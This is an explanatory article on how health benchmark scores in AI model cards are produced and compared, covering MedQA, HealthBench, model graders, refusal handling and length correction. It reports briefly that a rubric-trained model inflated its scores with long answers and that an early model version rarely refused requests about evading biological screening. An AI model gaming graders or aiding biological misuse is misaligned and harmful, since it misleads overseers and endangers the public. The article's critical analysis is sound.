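# Health results in frontier AI model cards: whether reported gains are real and how far model graders can judge clinical answers

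## How health benchmarks and their graders work

A model card, also called a system card, is a document an AI laboratory publishes with a new model to report what it tested, how the model scored, and usually how earlier models scored on the same tests. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the GPT-6 Astra model on September 3. It covers attempts to trick the model into harmful answers, the model's conduct as an agent, its factual errors and, in a separate section, its performance on health questions. Cards can change after release. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's health scores to correct a misconfiguration in the first runs.

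Health gets its own section largely because so many people ask chatbots about it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites figures from early 2026 that over 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT health questions, which made up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. It also cites a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, a medical search engine and chatbot for clinicians, and 15.6% used ChatGPT for clinical queries. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Karan Singhal, who runs OpenAI's health team, said the company's health testing is for AI researchers who need shared standards and healthcare organisations that want evidence about what the models can and cannot do. OpenAI also offers a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, so besides providing evidence,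 a good health score helps promote the company's product.

### Multiple-choice exams

For years, researchers usually tested language models on medicine by giving them a doctor's exam. The best-known set is MedQA, compiled in 2020 from questions on public websites. The questions follow the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise in the US. Each one describes a patient and offers a few possible answers, only one of them correct. Marking needs no judgement because a short program compares the letter the model chose with the answer key.

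Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard run by an independent testing company, includes a sample question about a 27-year-old woman with chronic bronchitis and a genetic disease of a chloride transporter. It asks which complication of a vitamin deficiency she is likely to have. The model has to recognise cystic fibrosis, recall that the disease impairs the absorption of fat and fat-soluble vitamins, and pick slow blood clotting, the option that fits a lack of vitamin K. Answering the question takes several steps of medical reasoning, and it would have been a respectable test in 2022.

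The test no longer separates the leading models. On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT-3.5 scored 58%, GPT-4o scored 88%, and the top nine models all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, ranked first, ahead of GPT-5.4, from 2026, which suggests that the ranking no longer reflected meaningful differences between the models. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models.

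Then came the perfect score. On September 8, 2026 Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that OpenEvidence's Darwin model had reached 100% on MedQA. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. In questions, those percentages come to two, five and six mistakes. (OpenEvidence had earlier announced 100% on the USMLE itself, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reported. That was a separate claim about a different set of questions.)

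Six questions out of 660 is a thin margin, and some MedQA questions are faulty. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, ran o1 on the standard test set of 1,273 questions and traced the 63 it got wrong back to their source exam bank. Fourteen depended on a figure that MedQA had left out. One of these asks the reader to interpret a patient's pressure-volume loop, a graph of the heart's pumping cycle, but doesn't include the graph. Another twelve had ambiguities that the exam bank had since fixed. One describes an infant with a heart murmur and trouble feeding, and only the corrected version mentions the muscle spasms that point to the right genetic disorder. So 26 of o1's 63 wrong answers (41%) were due to faults in the test.

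The true number of faulty questions is probably higher, because the audit covered only the ones o1 got wrong. Faulty questions make scores near 100% hard to interpret. A model that matches the answer key on a question with a missing graph has either guessed correctly or seen the question before, and neither shows medical skill. Darwin's 100% is also based on 660 questions, about half as many as in the standard test set, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages on the Vals AI leaderboard.

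The options in multiple-choice questions also give away information. In *ReMedQA*, a reworked version of three medical question sets, some models chose the right option more than half the time without seeing the question, while random guessing among four options would succeed a quarter of the time. The same models also changed their answers when the researchers altered the options or the format, so a high score on one version of the questions did not guarantee correct answers on another.

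Patients also don't give four possible answers to choose from, as a multiple-choice exam does. They leave out the important symptom or ask about the wrong thing. A good reply may be to ask them a question or tell them to go to hospital now, but an exam's answer key doesn't allow for either response.

### The HealthBench family

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how chatbots reply in conversations about health. It worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations, each ending where the chatbot has to reply. The model under test replies in its own words, so there is no answer key. Instead, physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing criteria that a reply either meets or does not. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with positive points for things a good reply should do and negative points for things it should not do, such as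 inventing clinical details.

The following figures come from the documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test maintained by the UK AI Security Institute. The test has more than 48,000 criteria, or close to ten per conversation. The conversations fall into seven themes, the largest of which are global health, meaning care in places with different resources and customs (1,097 conversations), and replying under medical uncertainty (1,071). Emergencies account for 482. A second set of labels sorts the criteria by the quality they test: 39% concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. The large share for completeness helps to explain why longer replies tend to score higher and why OpenAI now corrects its scores for length.

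OpenAI reports four sets under the HealthBench name, and readers who confuse them will misread the table in the Astra card. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations selected from the full 5,000. In the charts OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5 in 2025, its older o3 model scored 59.8% on the full set and 31.6% on Hard.

HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 of the conversations, but it scores them only on 34 standard criteria about important behaviours, on which several physicians agreed. The five OpenAI models in the Astra card all score between 95.1 and 95.6. When scores are this high, a rise of a few tenths means little, so the set is most useful for detecting a sudden drop, which would be worrying.

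HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, is a new set of conversations, this time with clinicians who want advice about a patient's care, help with writing and documentation, or answers to research questions. *InclusionMed* (2026), a benchmark collection that includes HealthBench Professional, describes 525 cases in which the model has to write the next reply, again with physician-written criteria for each case.

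| Set | Conversations | Scored on | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | Criteria written for each conversation | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,000 | The same, difficult conversations only | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 3,671 | 34 criteria with physician agreement | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 | Criteria written for each clinician's request | 60.5 | 64.7 |

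The table uses the length-adjusted scores from the Astra card, which compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's gain over Sol was 4.2, 3.5, 1.3 or zero points, depending on the set. OpenAI recommends Professional for measuring further progress because it believes the original HealthBench is nearing a noise ceiling, the level above which differences between models reflect disagreement among the markers more than the quality of the replies. It also found that gains on Professional were much better at predicting gains on its other, unpublished health tests. That is a sensible reason to prefer Professional, though outsiders cannot check those tests.

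These sets leave room to tell models apart. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 99.1% on MedQA. The first score is a share of points and the second a share of questions, so the gap doesn't mean that the model knows less medicine when it talks to a doctor.

Physicians' scores help in interpreting the scores of models. Inspect Evals lists the results from OpenAI's original study, in which physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored 13%. Physicians who could work from the replies of April 2025 models scored 48%, and those models alone scored 49%. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that on HealthBench Professional, physician-written replies scored 43.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. HealthBench measures how much of what physicians wanted to see in a written reply is included, so a score of 13%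 does not mean that doctors are wrong about the other 87% of medicine. Doctors also do not normally write long chat replies to strangers, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledged, according to The Decoder's 2025 article *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

### From criteria to a score

The arithmetic is simple. For one conversation:

score = (points of every criterion the reply meets, positive and negative) ÷ (total of all the positive points)

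The benchmark score is the average of these over all the conversations, and laboratories usually print it on a scale of 0 to 100.

Suppose a man of 58 writes that he has had pressure in his chest for an hour, that aspirin makes his throat swell, and that he would like to know whether he can wait until morning. The model tells him in plain words to call an ambulance at once, and to chew an aspirin while he waits. The rubric might look like this:

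| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call emergency services now | +10 | Met | +10 |
| Tells him not to drive himself to hospital | +5 | Not met | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | +3 |
| Recommends aspirin despite the allergy | −8 | Met | −8 |

The positive points add up to 18, and the reply earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5, so its score is 5/18, or 28%. The criterion on the last line is negative, so "met" means that the reply made the mistake described and loses points.

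The formula has some consequences that are easy to miss. A score can fall below zero. A reply that did nothing except recommend the aspirin would get −8/18, or −44%. Single conversations keep their negative scores, but Inspect Evals cuts the final average off at zero, so a printed 0 can hide a worse result. (In OpenAI's 2025 charts GPT-4o had exactly 0.0 on HealthBench Hard.)

How much a mistake lowers the score also depends on the rest of the rubric. The aspirin mistake lowers it by 44 percentage points here because the positive criteria total only 18 points. If they totalled 60, the same −8 would lower it by 13. Every conversation counts equally in the average, whether its rubric is long or short. The points reflect how serious a physician thought a mistake was within one conversation, and they are hard to compare across conversations.

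The final score also doesn't show which criteria a reply met. A reply that warned him not to drive and used plain language, but didn't tell him to call an ambulance or mention aspirin, would earn 8 of 18 points (44%), far more than the reply above. Many doctors would consider it the worse reply because the man might stay at home overnight. Averaging scores over thousands of conversations hides such trade-offs.

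### What the grader does

A full run of HealthBench needs more than 48,000 verdicts for each model tested, far too many for physicians to give every time a laboratory has a new model. Instead, a second language model, the grader, fills in the "Verdict" column. This arrangement is generally called "LLM-as-a-judge".

In the Inspect Evals version, the grader receives the conversation with the model's reply, a single criterion, and an instruction to return its verdict in a fixed format. Each criterion gets its own call, so a single conversation can take 10 to 20 calls. Ordinary code adds up the points, and the grader never receives the total or rates the reply as a whole.

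OpenAI's original grader was GPT-4.1, while Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o mini by default. Any capable model can serve as the grader, so a score depends partly on which one is chosen. OpenAI also released 60,896 physician verdicts on sample replies, which lets anyone measure how often a grader agrees with physicians.

An alternative is to show the grader the whole reply and ask for one overall mark, say from 1 to 10. This is cheaper because it takes only one call per reply, and it doesn't need physicians to write criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which language-model judges agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

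But when a grader gives a single mark, the result depends on its medical knowledge and on how it weighs a missed emergency against a pleasant tone. A confident, well-organised reply may score well for the wrong reasons, and a 6 out of 10 doesn't show which part of the reply lost the four points. With criteria, physicians do much of this work in advance by deciding what a reply should contain and how many points each item is worth. The grader then has the narrower task of checking the reply against the list. Its verdicts can also be checked item by item, so a physician who thinks the chest-pain reply deserved a lower score can see whether the grader got the line on aspirin wrong.

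Some criteria require more of the grader than careful reading, though. "Tells him to call emergency services now" requires little else, but one criterion in the Inspect Evals documentation deducts 8 points if the reply "fabricates additional clinical information", so the grader has to be able to identify false clinical information. Others require a judgement about what a suitable reply would be. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the wording of the Consensus criteria, about 70% were classed as normative, meaning that they concern what a reply should do and not only what it states. That figure is rough because the three models differed a good deal over which criteria were normative.

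Grading by criteria can also miss errors that an overall mark might catch, because the grader judges only what is on the list. If no physician had written the criterion about aspirin, the chest-pain reply would have scored 13 of 18, or 72%, despite its dangerous advice. The grader also can't give partial credit for a criterion, so a reply that hints at calling an ambulance can get the same verdict as one that insists on it.

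The reply could also score 72% if the rubric includes the line about aspirin but the grader misses the mistake. It would again get 13 of 18 points, and readers couldn't tell from the score whether the reply was safe or the grader had misjudged an unsafe one. That single wrong verdict would raise the conversation's score by 44 percentage points.

By comparison, Astra's score on HealthBench Professional in the Astra card was 4.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's before the correction for length. A 44-point increase in about 48 of the 525 conversations would produce the same gain. Astra may have written better replies in many conversations, or its replies may have been no better but worded in a way that earned more lenient verdicts. A reader of any reported gain therefore has to ask both whether the answers improved and whether the grader could detect an improvement.

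## What each laboratory ran and which scores can be compared

Astra's 4.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, after correction for length, means little unless OpenAI tested both models the same way. Every health score depends partly on the testers' choices, which some model cards list and others mostly omit. Six settings are worth checking before reading the scores: the grader, the reasoning effort, the number of trials, the tools and prompts, the treatment of refusals, and the error bars.

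### Six settings behind a score

A stricter grader lowers every score in the table. OpenAI graded the original HealthBench with GPT-4.1 and HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort.

Reasoning effort is how much a model thinks before it answers. Developers can usually set it from none or low up to a maximum, and more thinking tends to raise scores but takes longer and costs more. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result among the effort levels OpenAI tried. Picking the best of several runs raises a score slightly even when effort makes no difference. If a model's true score were 60 at each of five levels, and chance varied each run's score with a standard deviation of about one point, the highest of the five would average about 61.2.

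OpenAI has sometimes been more informative. In an earlier card for the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI plotted performance against effort level, so readers could see how much thinking each result took. The card for the August update of those models is harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company ran safety tests at the lowest effort available to users and capability tests at the highest. But it describes HealthBench as a test of both performance and safety, and it does not say in the health section which effort level it used.

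The number of trials matters because a model words its answer differently each time, and the grader may score the same answer differently on a second reading. Averaging several trials reduces this variation. For its main comparisons on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI averages the scores of eight answers to each question.

Tools and prompts can change what a test measures. A model with web search can look up a drug dose that a model without it must recall from training. The harness, the software that passes text to and from the model, can also have a large effect. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% with the test makers' standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. With reasoning effort set to none, it still scored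 96.7% in OpenAI's harness. HealthBench requires only one written reply, so the harness matters much less there, but instructions and search could still affect the result.

Refusals are a problem because some models decline certain medical or biological questions, and the tester has to decide how to score a refusal. Error bars show how far chance could have moved a score. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a one-point gain is real or due to chance.

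### The Astra and Opus 5 cards side by side

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, gives most of these settings next to its health results, while the health section of the Astra card gives almost none.

| Setting | GPT-6 Astra card | Claude Opus 5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Not stated | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Reasoning effort | Not stated | Maximum |
| Trials | Not stated | Five |
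| Tools and prompts | Tools not stated; prompts don't mention the length penalty | No tools |
| Error bars | None | 95% intervals |

The Astra launch post provides some of the missing details. In a footnote about the Claude models, OpenAI says it followed the intended procedure for HealthBench Professional, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. It presumably did the same for its own models. But the launch post and the model card give different scores for Astra, so the settings used for one may not apply to the other.

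The health table reports gains as small as 1.3 points without error bars or any statement of statistical significance. This omission is harder to excuse because, in the same card, OpenAI prints 95% intervals for its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful help from a model) and describes a small drop on one image-safety test as not statistically significant. The health table does account for answer length, giving raw scores, length-adjusted scores and the average number of characters for every model.

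The Opus 5 card is easier to check, and an outside team could try to repeat the test from its description. But an Anthropic model graded another Anthropic model, just as an OpenAI model probably graded Astra, and disclosing this problem doesn't correct for it.

OpenAI kept HealthBench in the cards it published after Astra's launch. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October 7, has sections on HealthBench and MentalHealthBench. So does *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. When OpenAI released its next flagship in November, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had headings for professional work, computer use, code, cybersecurity and safety, but none for health.

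### Why scores from two cards cannot be subtracted

Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, has two scores on HealthBench Professional. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*, a leaderboard that collects published results, ranks it first with 66.0. The leaderboard marks all four entries as self-reported and none as verified. OpenAI got 60.9 when it ran Fable 5 for the Astra launch post.

Someone who compared the self-reported 66.0 with the 64.7 in the Astra card would conclude that Fable 5 was ahead by 1.3 points. Under OpenAI's settings, Fable 5 was behind by 3.8. The difference between two published scores combines two things:

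published gap = gap between the models under the same settings + gap between the settings for the same model

With the numbers for Fable 5 and Astra, that is:

66.0 − 64.7 = (60.9 − 64.7) + (66.0 − 60.9)

1.3 = −3.8 + 5.1

The change of settings raised Fable 5's score by 5.1 points, which is more than the gap between the two models and in the opposite direction. If the 66.0 is a raw score, the correction for length might explain much of the difference, since it lowered Astra's score by 3.5 points. A more lenient grader or a different treatment of refusals could also have contributed. The scores don't show which laboratory's settings were fairer.

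A change of settings affects each model differently, so adding 5.1 points to every OpenAI score would not make those scores comparable with Anthropic's. A length correction lowers a wordy model's score more than a brief one's, and web search helps most where a model's memory is weak. The 5.1-point figure applies only to Fable 5, and finding the figure for Astra would mean running Astra under Anthropic's settings.

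Comparing two cards from the same laboratory is only slightly safer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional in the Astra card and 54.0 in the August card, with the same length correction in both. The scores appear to differ mainly because OpenAI had two models called GPT-5.6 Sol. It released one in July, which stayed in use in its coding agent Codex and in ChatGPT Work, and another in August for ordinary conversations in ChatGPT.

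| Version of GPT-5.6 Sol | Professional, length-adjusted | Professional, raw | HealthBench Hard, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the August card | 54.0 | 56.6 | 31.4 |
| In the Astra card | 60.5 | 64.1 | 33.1 |

OpenAI says in a footnote to the launch post that its figures for Sol refer to the version in Codex, Work and the API (the service through which developers use its models), and calls the ChatGPT version "slightly different". The two versions' scores on HealthBench Professional differ by 6.5 points, which is more than Astra's gain over Sol. Some of that difference may come from reasoning effort rather than the models themselves. Still, subscribers using ChatGPT in late August were not using the model that scored 60.5. Users on the free plan had another default model, apparently GPT-5.6 Luna, whose August version scored 44.1.

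In the Astra card, OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. In the section on safety tests, it adds that graders, datasets and policies change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. The same caution makes sense for health scores. The safest comparison is between two models in the same table that the laboratory ran with the same grader and settings.

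### When a laboratory prints a rival's score

Most launch posts include competitors' scores. A laboratory can copy the score its rival published, take one from an independent leaderboard, or run the rival's model itself. OpenAI's Astra launch post mixes these methods. For OSWorld, a test of computer use, the Claude scores come from the benchmark's developers. For BenchCAD, a design test, OpenAI appears to have copied Claude's scores from Anthropic, since it refers readers to Anthropic's card for the changes to the test behind those scores. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself.

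| Model | HealthBench Professional in the launch post | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | OpenAI's run |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | OpenAI's run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | OpenAI's run |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | OpenAI's run, with Claude Opus 5 answering questions that Fable 5.1 refused |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 | OpenAI's run |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 | Not stated |

Running rivals' models is the best of these methods for comparing scores, because every answer can go to the same grader and get the same correction for length. This fixes the largest problem with subtracting one card's score from another's. But the company running the tests also wants its own models to score best. OpenAI wrote the benchmark, chose its own model as the grader and decided how to treat Anthropic's refusals. It also knows its own models better than Anthropic's and has little reason to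 search at length for the prompt that works best with Claude. The comparison could therefore favor OpenAI's models even if the company acted in good faith, and a table made by Anthropic could favor Claude for the same reasons.

Gemini 3.8 Flash came last, but it belongs to Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so its result is weak evidence of how Google's strongest model would have done. OpenAI's footnote about running the test covers only the Claude models, so it is unclear where Google's score came from.

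### Corrections after publication

The scores in the launch post began to change within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for Fortune. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, then withdrew it and republished it with different numbers. It told Fortune that it couldn't disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

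Two of the edits changed health scores, and both raised the scores of Anthropic models. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 went from 56.6 to 58.1 and Claude Opus 5 went from 54.5 to 56.4. Astra scored 63.4, so its lead over Opus 5 fell from 8.9 points to 7.0. Forlini also wrote that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards rather than OpenAI's own tests. In this case, OpenAI's footnote shows that it tested the models itself, so the edits changed its own measurements of a competitor.

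Other scores changed and then changed back. Astra's rate on an internal test of hallucinations, or made-up claims, fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Fable 5.1's score dropped from 87.8% to 78% and had risen to 83% when Fortune published its article on September 4. OpenAI later restored it to 87.8%. A company spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the harness and the particular run. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that small gaps in the table, such as Fable 5's 0.4-point lead over Sol, are weak evidence of a real difference.

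The September 22 correction to the system card changed Astra's own health scores. OpenAI doesn't list the old values or say what was misconfigured in the first runs. The launch post gives Astra 63.4 on HealthBench Professional and the revised card gives 64.7, so the correction probably added 1.3 points. A different effort level is unlikely to explain the increase, because OpenAI described 63.4 as the maximum at any effort. A higher score would have to come from new runs or new grading.

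Sol's score was 60.5 in both places, so the correction raised the reported gain over Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2 and accounts for about 30% of the gain now in the card. OpenAI was right to correct the faulty run. But laboratories have more reason to investigate a disappointing score than a good one, so errors that lower a new model's score may be more likely to be found. OpenAI could have addressed this concern by describing the fault and saying whether it had checked the other four models in the table for it.

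Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at the data company Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late changes are common because the model, its settings and the grading are often still shifting in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a number. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical. They said that rerunning tests under different conditions to get a higher score, known as "benchmaxxing", takes little time and helps with marketing. They also complained that the Astra card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

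### Refusals and fallback models

AI companies restrict what their models will say about biology because some biological knowledge could help someone make a weapon. A safety filter, usually a smaller model that reads the conversation, can block a question, or the main model can decline to answer it. Some systems then send the question to an older or less capable model, known as a fallback, which answers the user instead.

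OpenAI reports a score of 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional. When Anthropic's system refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Claude Opus 5 instead. The score therefore combines the two models' results, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 525 answers came from each.

How refusals are scored can change a model's result considerably. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the questions and averages 62 on the rest, and a fallback model would average 50 on the refused ones. The overall score is 62 if refusals are excluded, 60.8 if the fallback model answers them, and 55.8 if they count as zero.

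| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the refused questions out | 62 | 62.0 |
| Use the fallback model's answers | 0.9 × 62 + 0.1 × 50 | 60.8 |
| Give each refusal zero points | 0.9 × 62 + 0.1 × 0 | 55.8 |

The three scores are reasonable measures of different things. The first is closest to what the model knows, the second to what users get if their product has a fallback, and the third to what they get if it doesn't. If a clinic's software doesn't pass refused questions on to Opus 5, the clinic would get refusals to questions that were answered in OpenAI's test, so the score of 58.1 would overstate how useful Fable 5.1 is to that clinic.

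Fallback also makes it hard to compare Anthropic's own models. In OpenAI's table, Fable 5.1 scored 2.8 points lower than the older Fable 5. This may reflect a real decline in health performance. However, Opus 5 scored lower than both, and OpenAI mentions a fallback only for Fable 5.1, so Opus 5's answers may have lowered Fable 5.1's average.

The Fable 5.1 column in the launch post mixes scores from a model with a fallback, scores from a less restricted version of it, and blank cells, and only the footnotes explain the differences. For two tests outside health, including one on exploiting software flaws, the scores in the Fable columns come from Claude Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. The cells for three life-science tests are blank because Fable 5 and 5.1 refused most of the questions.

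Laboratories can also change a model's refusal rate shortly before release. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological threats, tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra, all using the same underlying model, before OpenAI released it on November 17. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the separate safety filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards refused them throughout.

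Those requests were deliberately dangerous, and a doctor's question about a drug interaction is unlikely to trigger the same safeguards. Questions about infections, toxins or vaccines are more likely to. A model tested with few safeguards could therefore score higher on health questions than the released product would. The score could also be too low if the laboratory tested with strict filters and later relaxed them. To rule out both errors, the model card has to state which safeguards were on during the health tests and how many questions the model refused.

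### One tester for every model

An outside organisation that runs every model itself avoids many of these problems. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, has built a *Healthcare & Medical Index* that combines scores for medical knowledge, clinical reasoning, reading long patient records, multi-step office work and avoiding made-up claims. The company weights each ability by how often it is needed for the tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations. Medical and health knowledge counts for 25% of the total.

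Artificial Analysis runs all the underlying tests, so two models' scores are much less likely to differ because of the grader, the prompt or the treatment of refusals. It also doesn't sell a competing chatbot. Its index is therefore a better guide than two model cards to which laboratory's model is ahead, and probably a better guide than either laboratory's launch table.

The index can't replace the HealthBench results, though. It mixes several kinds of work, so a model could score higher by handling long records better while giving patients the same advice as before. Its weights reflect how common each task is, so they may understate the importance of rare tasks such as recognising an emergency. The same grader scores every model, but it can still be wrong. If it misses dangerous advice, it does so for every model, and the ranking may favour whichever model gives that advice most confidently.

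Independent results can also differ from a launch post's overall message. On Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, which covers much more than health, Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Fable 5.1 65.7. OpenAI printed those figures in its own post, a few tables above the one in which Astra leads Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional. The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. TNW reported that Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private questions. The figures above come from version 4.1.1, so they can't be subtracted from version 4.2 scores, just as scores from two model cards can't be subtracted from each other.

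## Correcting scores for answer length

Even when a laboratory tests two models with the same grader and settings, one can score higher just by writing more. The chest-pain reply in the first section missed 5 of its 18 available points because it didn't tell the man not to drive. A model that wrote three more paragraphs would probably have mentioned driving, along with cholesterol, stress tests and many other topics. The grader would have awarded the 5 points, and the other additions would not have lowered the score unless a physician had written a criterion penalizing them.

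NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, trained a fairly small medical model, KMed-31B, partly by rewarding answers that met rubric criteria, without explicitly limiting their length. Before any correction for length, the model scored 41.9 on HealthBench Hard, up from 23.0 for the model NAVER started with and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (38.6) and Claude Opus 5 (38.3). But its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for Sol. After NAVER applied OpenAI's correction for length, KMed-31B dropped to 25.3, behind Sol at 41.2 and Opus 5 at 32.0. Its gain over the starting model shrank from 18.9 points to 6.8.

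### The formula and three examples

OpenAI's correction takes away points for every character above 2,000 and adds points for every character below:

adjusted = raw − s × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

Length is the average number of characters in the final answer, and s is the penalty for each extra 500 characters. According to OpenAI, s is 3.92 points on Hard, 2.99 on the full HealthBench, 1.47 on Professional and 0.20 on Consensus. The penalty on Consensus is probably small because models already score about 95 there, so longer answers can add little.

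Astra's length-adjusted score on Professional is 68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) ÷ 500 = 64.7. The table gives the same calculation for other scores. The answer length for Opus 5 is an estimate, worked out backwards from its two scores.

| Model and test | Raw score | Average length | Correction | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Professional | 64.1 | 3,228 | −3.6 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Professional | 68.2 | 3,185 | −3.5 | 64.7 |
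| GPT-5.5, HealthBench | 58.4 | 2,313 | −1.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, HealthBench | 55.6 | 1,764 | +1.4 | 57.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Professional | 73.4 | about 6,600 | −13.6 | 59.8 |

Longer answers do not explain Astra's gain over Sol on Professional, which is 4.1 points before the correction and 4.2 after it. The two models' answers differ in length by only 43 characters on average, so almost any reasonable value of s would give the same result.

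The improvement from GPT-5.5 to Sol on HealthBench is much less clear. Sol's raw score is 2.8 points lower, but its adjusted score is 0.5 points higher because its answers are 549 characters shorter. OpenAI uses a length penalty of s = 2.99. The two models would tie at s = 2.55, and any smaller penalty would turn the reported improvement into a decline.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains the largest correction of the three, at 13.6 points. Anthropic says it used the method from OpenAI's HealthBench Professional paper, so its penalty was presumably also 1.47. That implies answers of roughly 6,600 characters, about twice as long as Astra's. The text of the card compares Opus 5 with Anthropic's older models by raw score, and Opus 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 13.1 points. Only the chart shows how much of that lead remains after the correction.

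The correction also brings different laboratories' results for Opus 5 closer together. On Professional, Anthropic got a raw score of 73.4, and NAVER, which ran the model with reasoning turned off, got 67.9. The adjusted scores were 59.8 and 57.8, and OpenAI's run for the Astra launch gave 56.4. The remaining differences could come from the grader or the reasoning effort.

### Why scores fell after 2025

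OpenAI's raw HealthBench scores are lower now than they were in 2025. In the table below, the 2025 scores for o3 and GPT-5 come from OpenAI's launch charts. Those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025), by Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues at Synduct. Synduct makes a competing medical assistant, but the team took these two scores from published results.

| Model | Year | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench Hard, raw |
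|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | 59.8 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 2025 | 67.2 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1, with thinking | 2025 | – | 40 |
| GPT-5.2, with thinking | 2025 | – | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 58.4 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 55.6 | 31.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 56.9 | 34.2 |

In the table, Astra scores lower than o3 and much lower than GPT-5. It also scores slightly below gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download and run, which scored 57.6 in OpenAI's chart. It seems unlikely that a company's flagship would answer health questions worse than these models a year later. The explanation matters because anyone who compares the two years' scores will see a decline.

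Answer length could explain all of GPT-5's and o3's leads over Astra. The 2025 charts don't give answer lengths, but the formula shows how long the answers would have had to be. For length alone to account for GPT-5's 10.3-point lead on HealthBench, its answers would have had to average about 3,480 characters, compared with 1,760 for Astra. Its 12-point lead on Hard would require an average of about 3,230. Those lengths are plausible, since Anthropic's raw and adjusted HealthBench scores for Opus 5 (67.1 and 57.8) imply answers of about 3,560 characters. o3 leads Astra by only 2.9 points on HealthBench, which an average of about 2,250 characters would explain. On Hard, Astra scores higher than o3 even without a correction.

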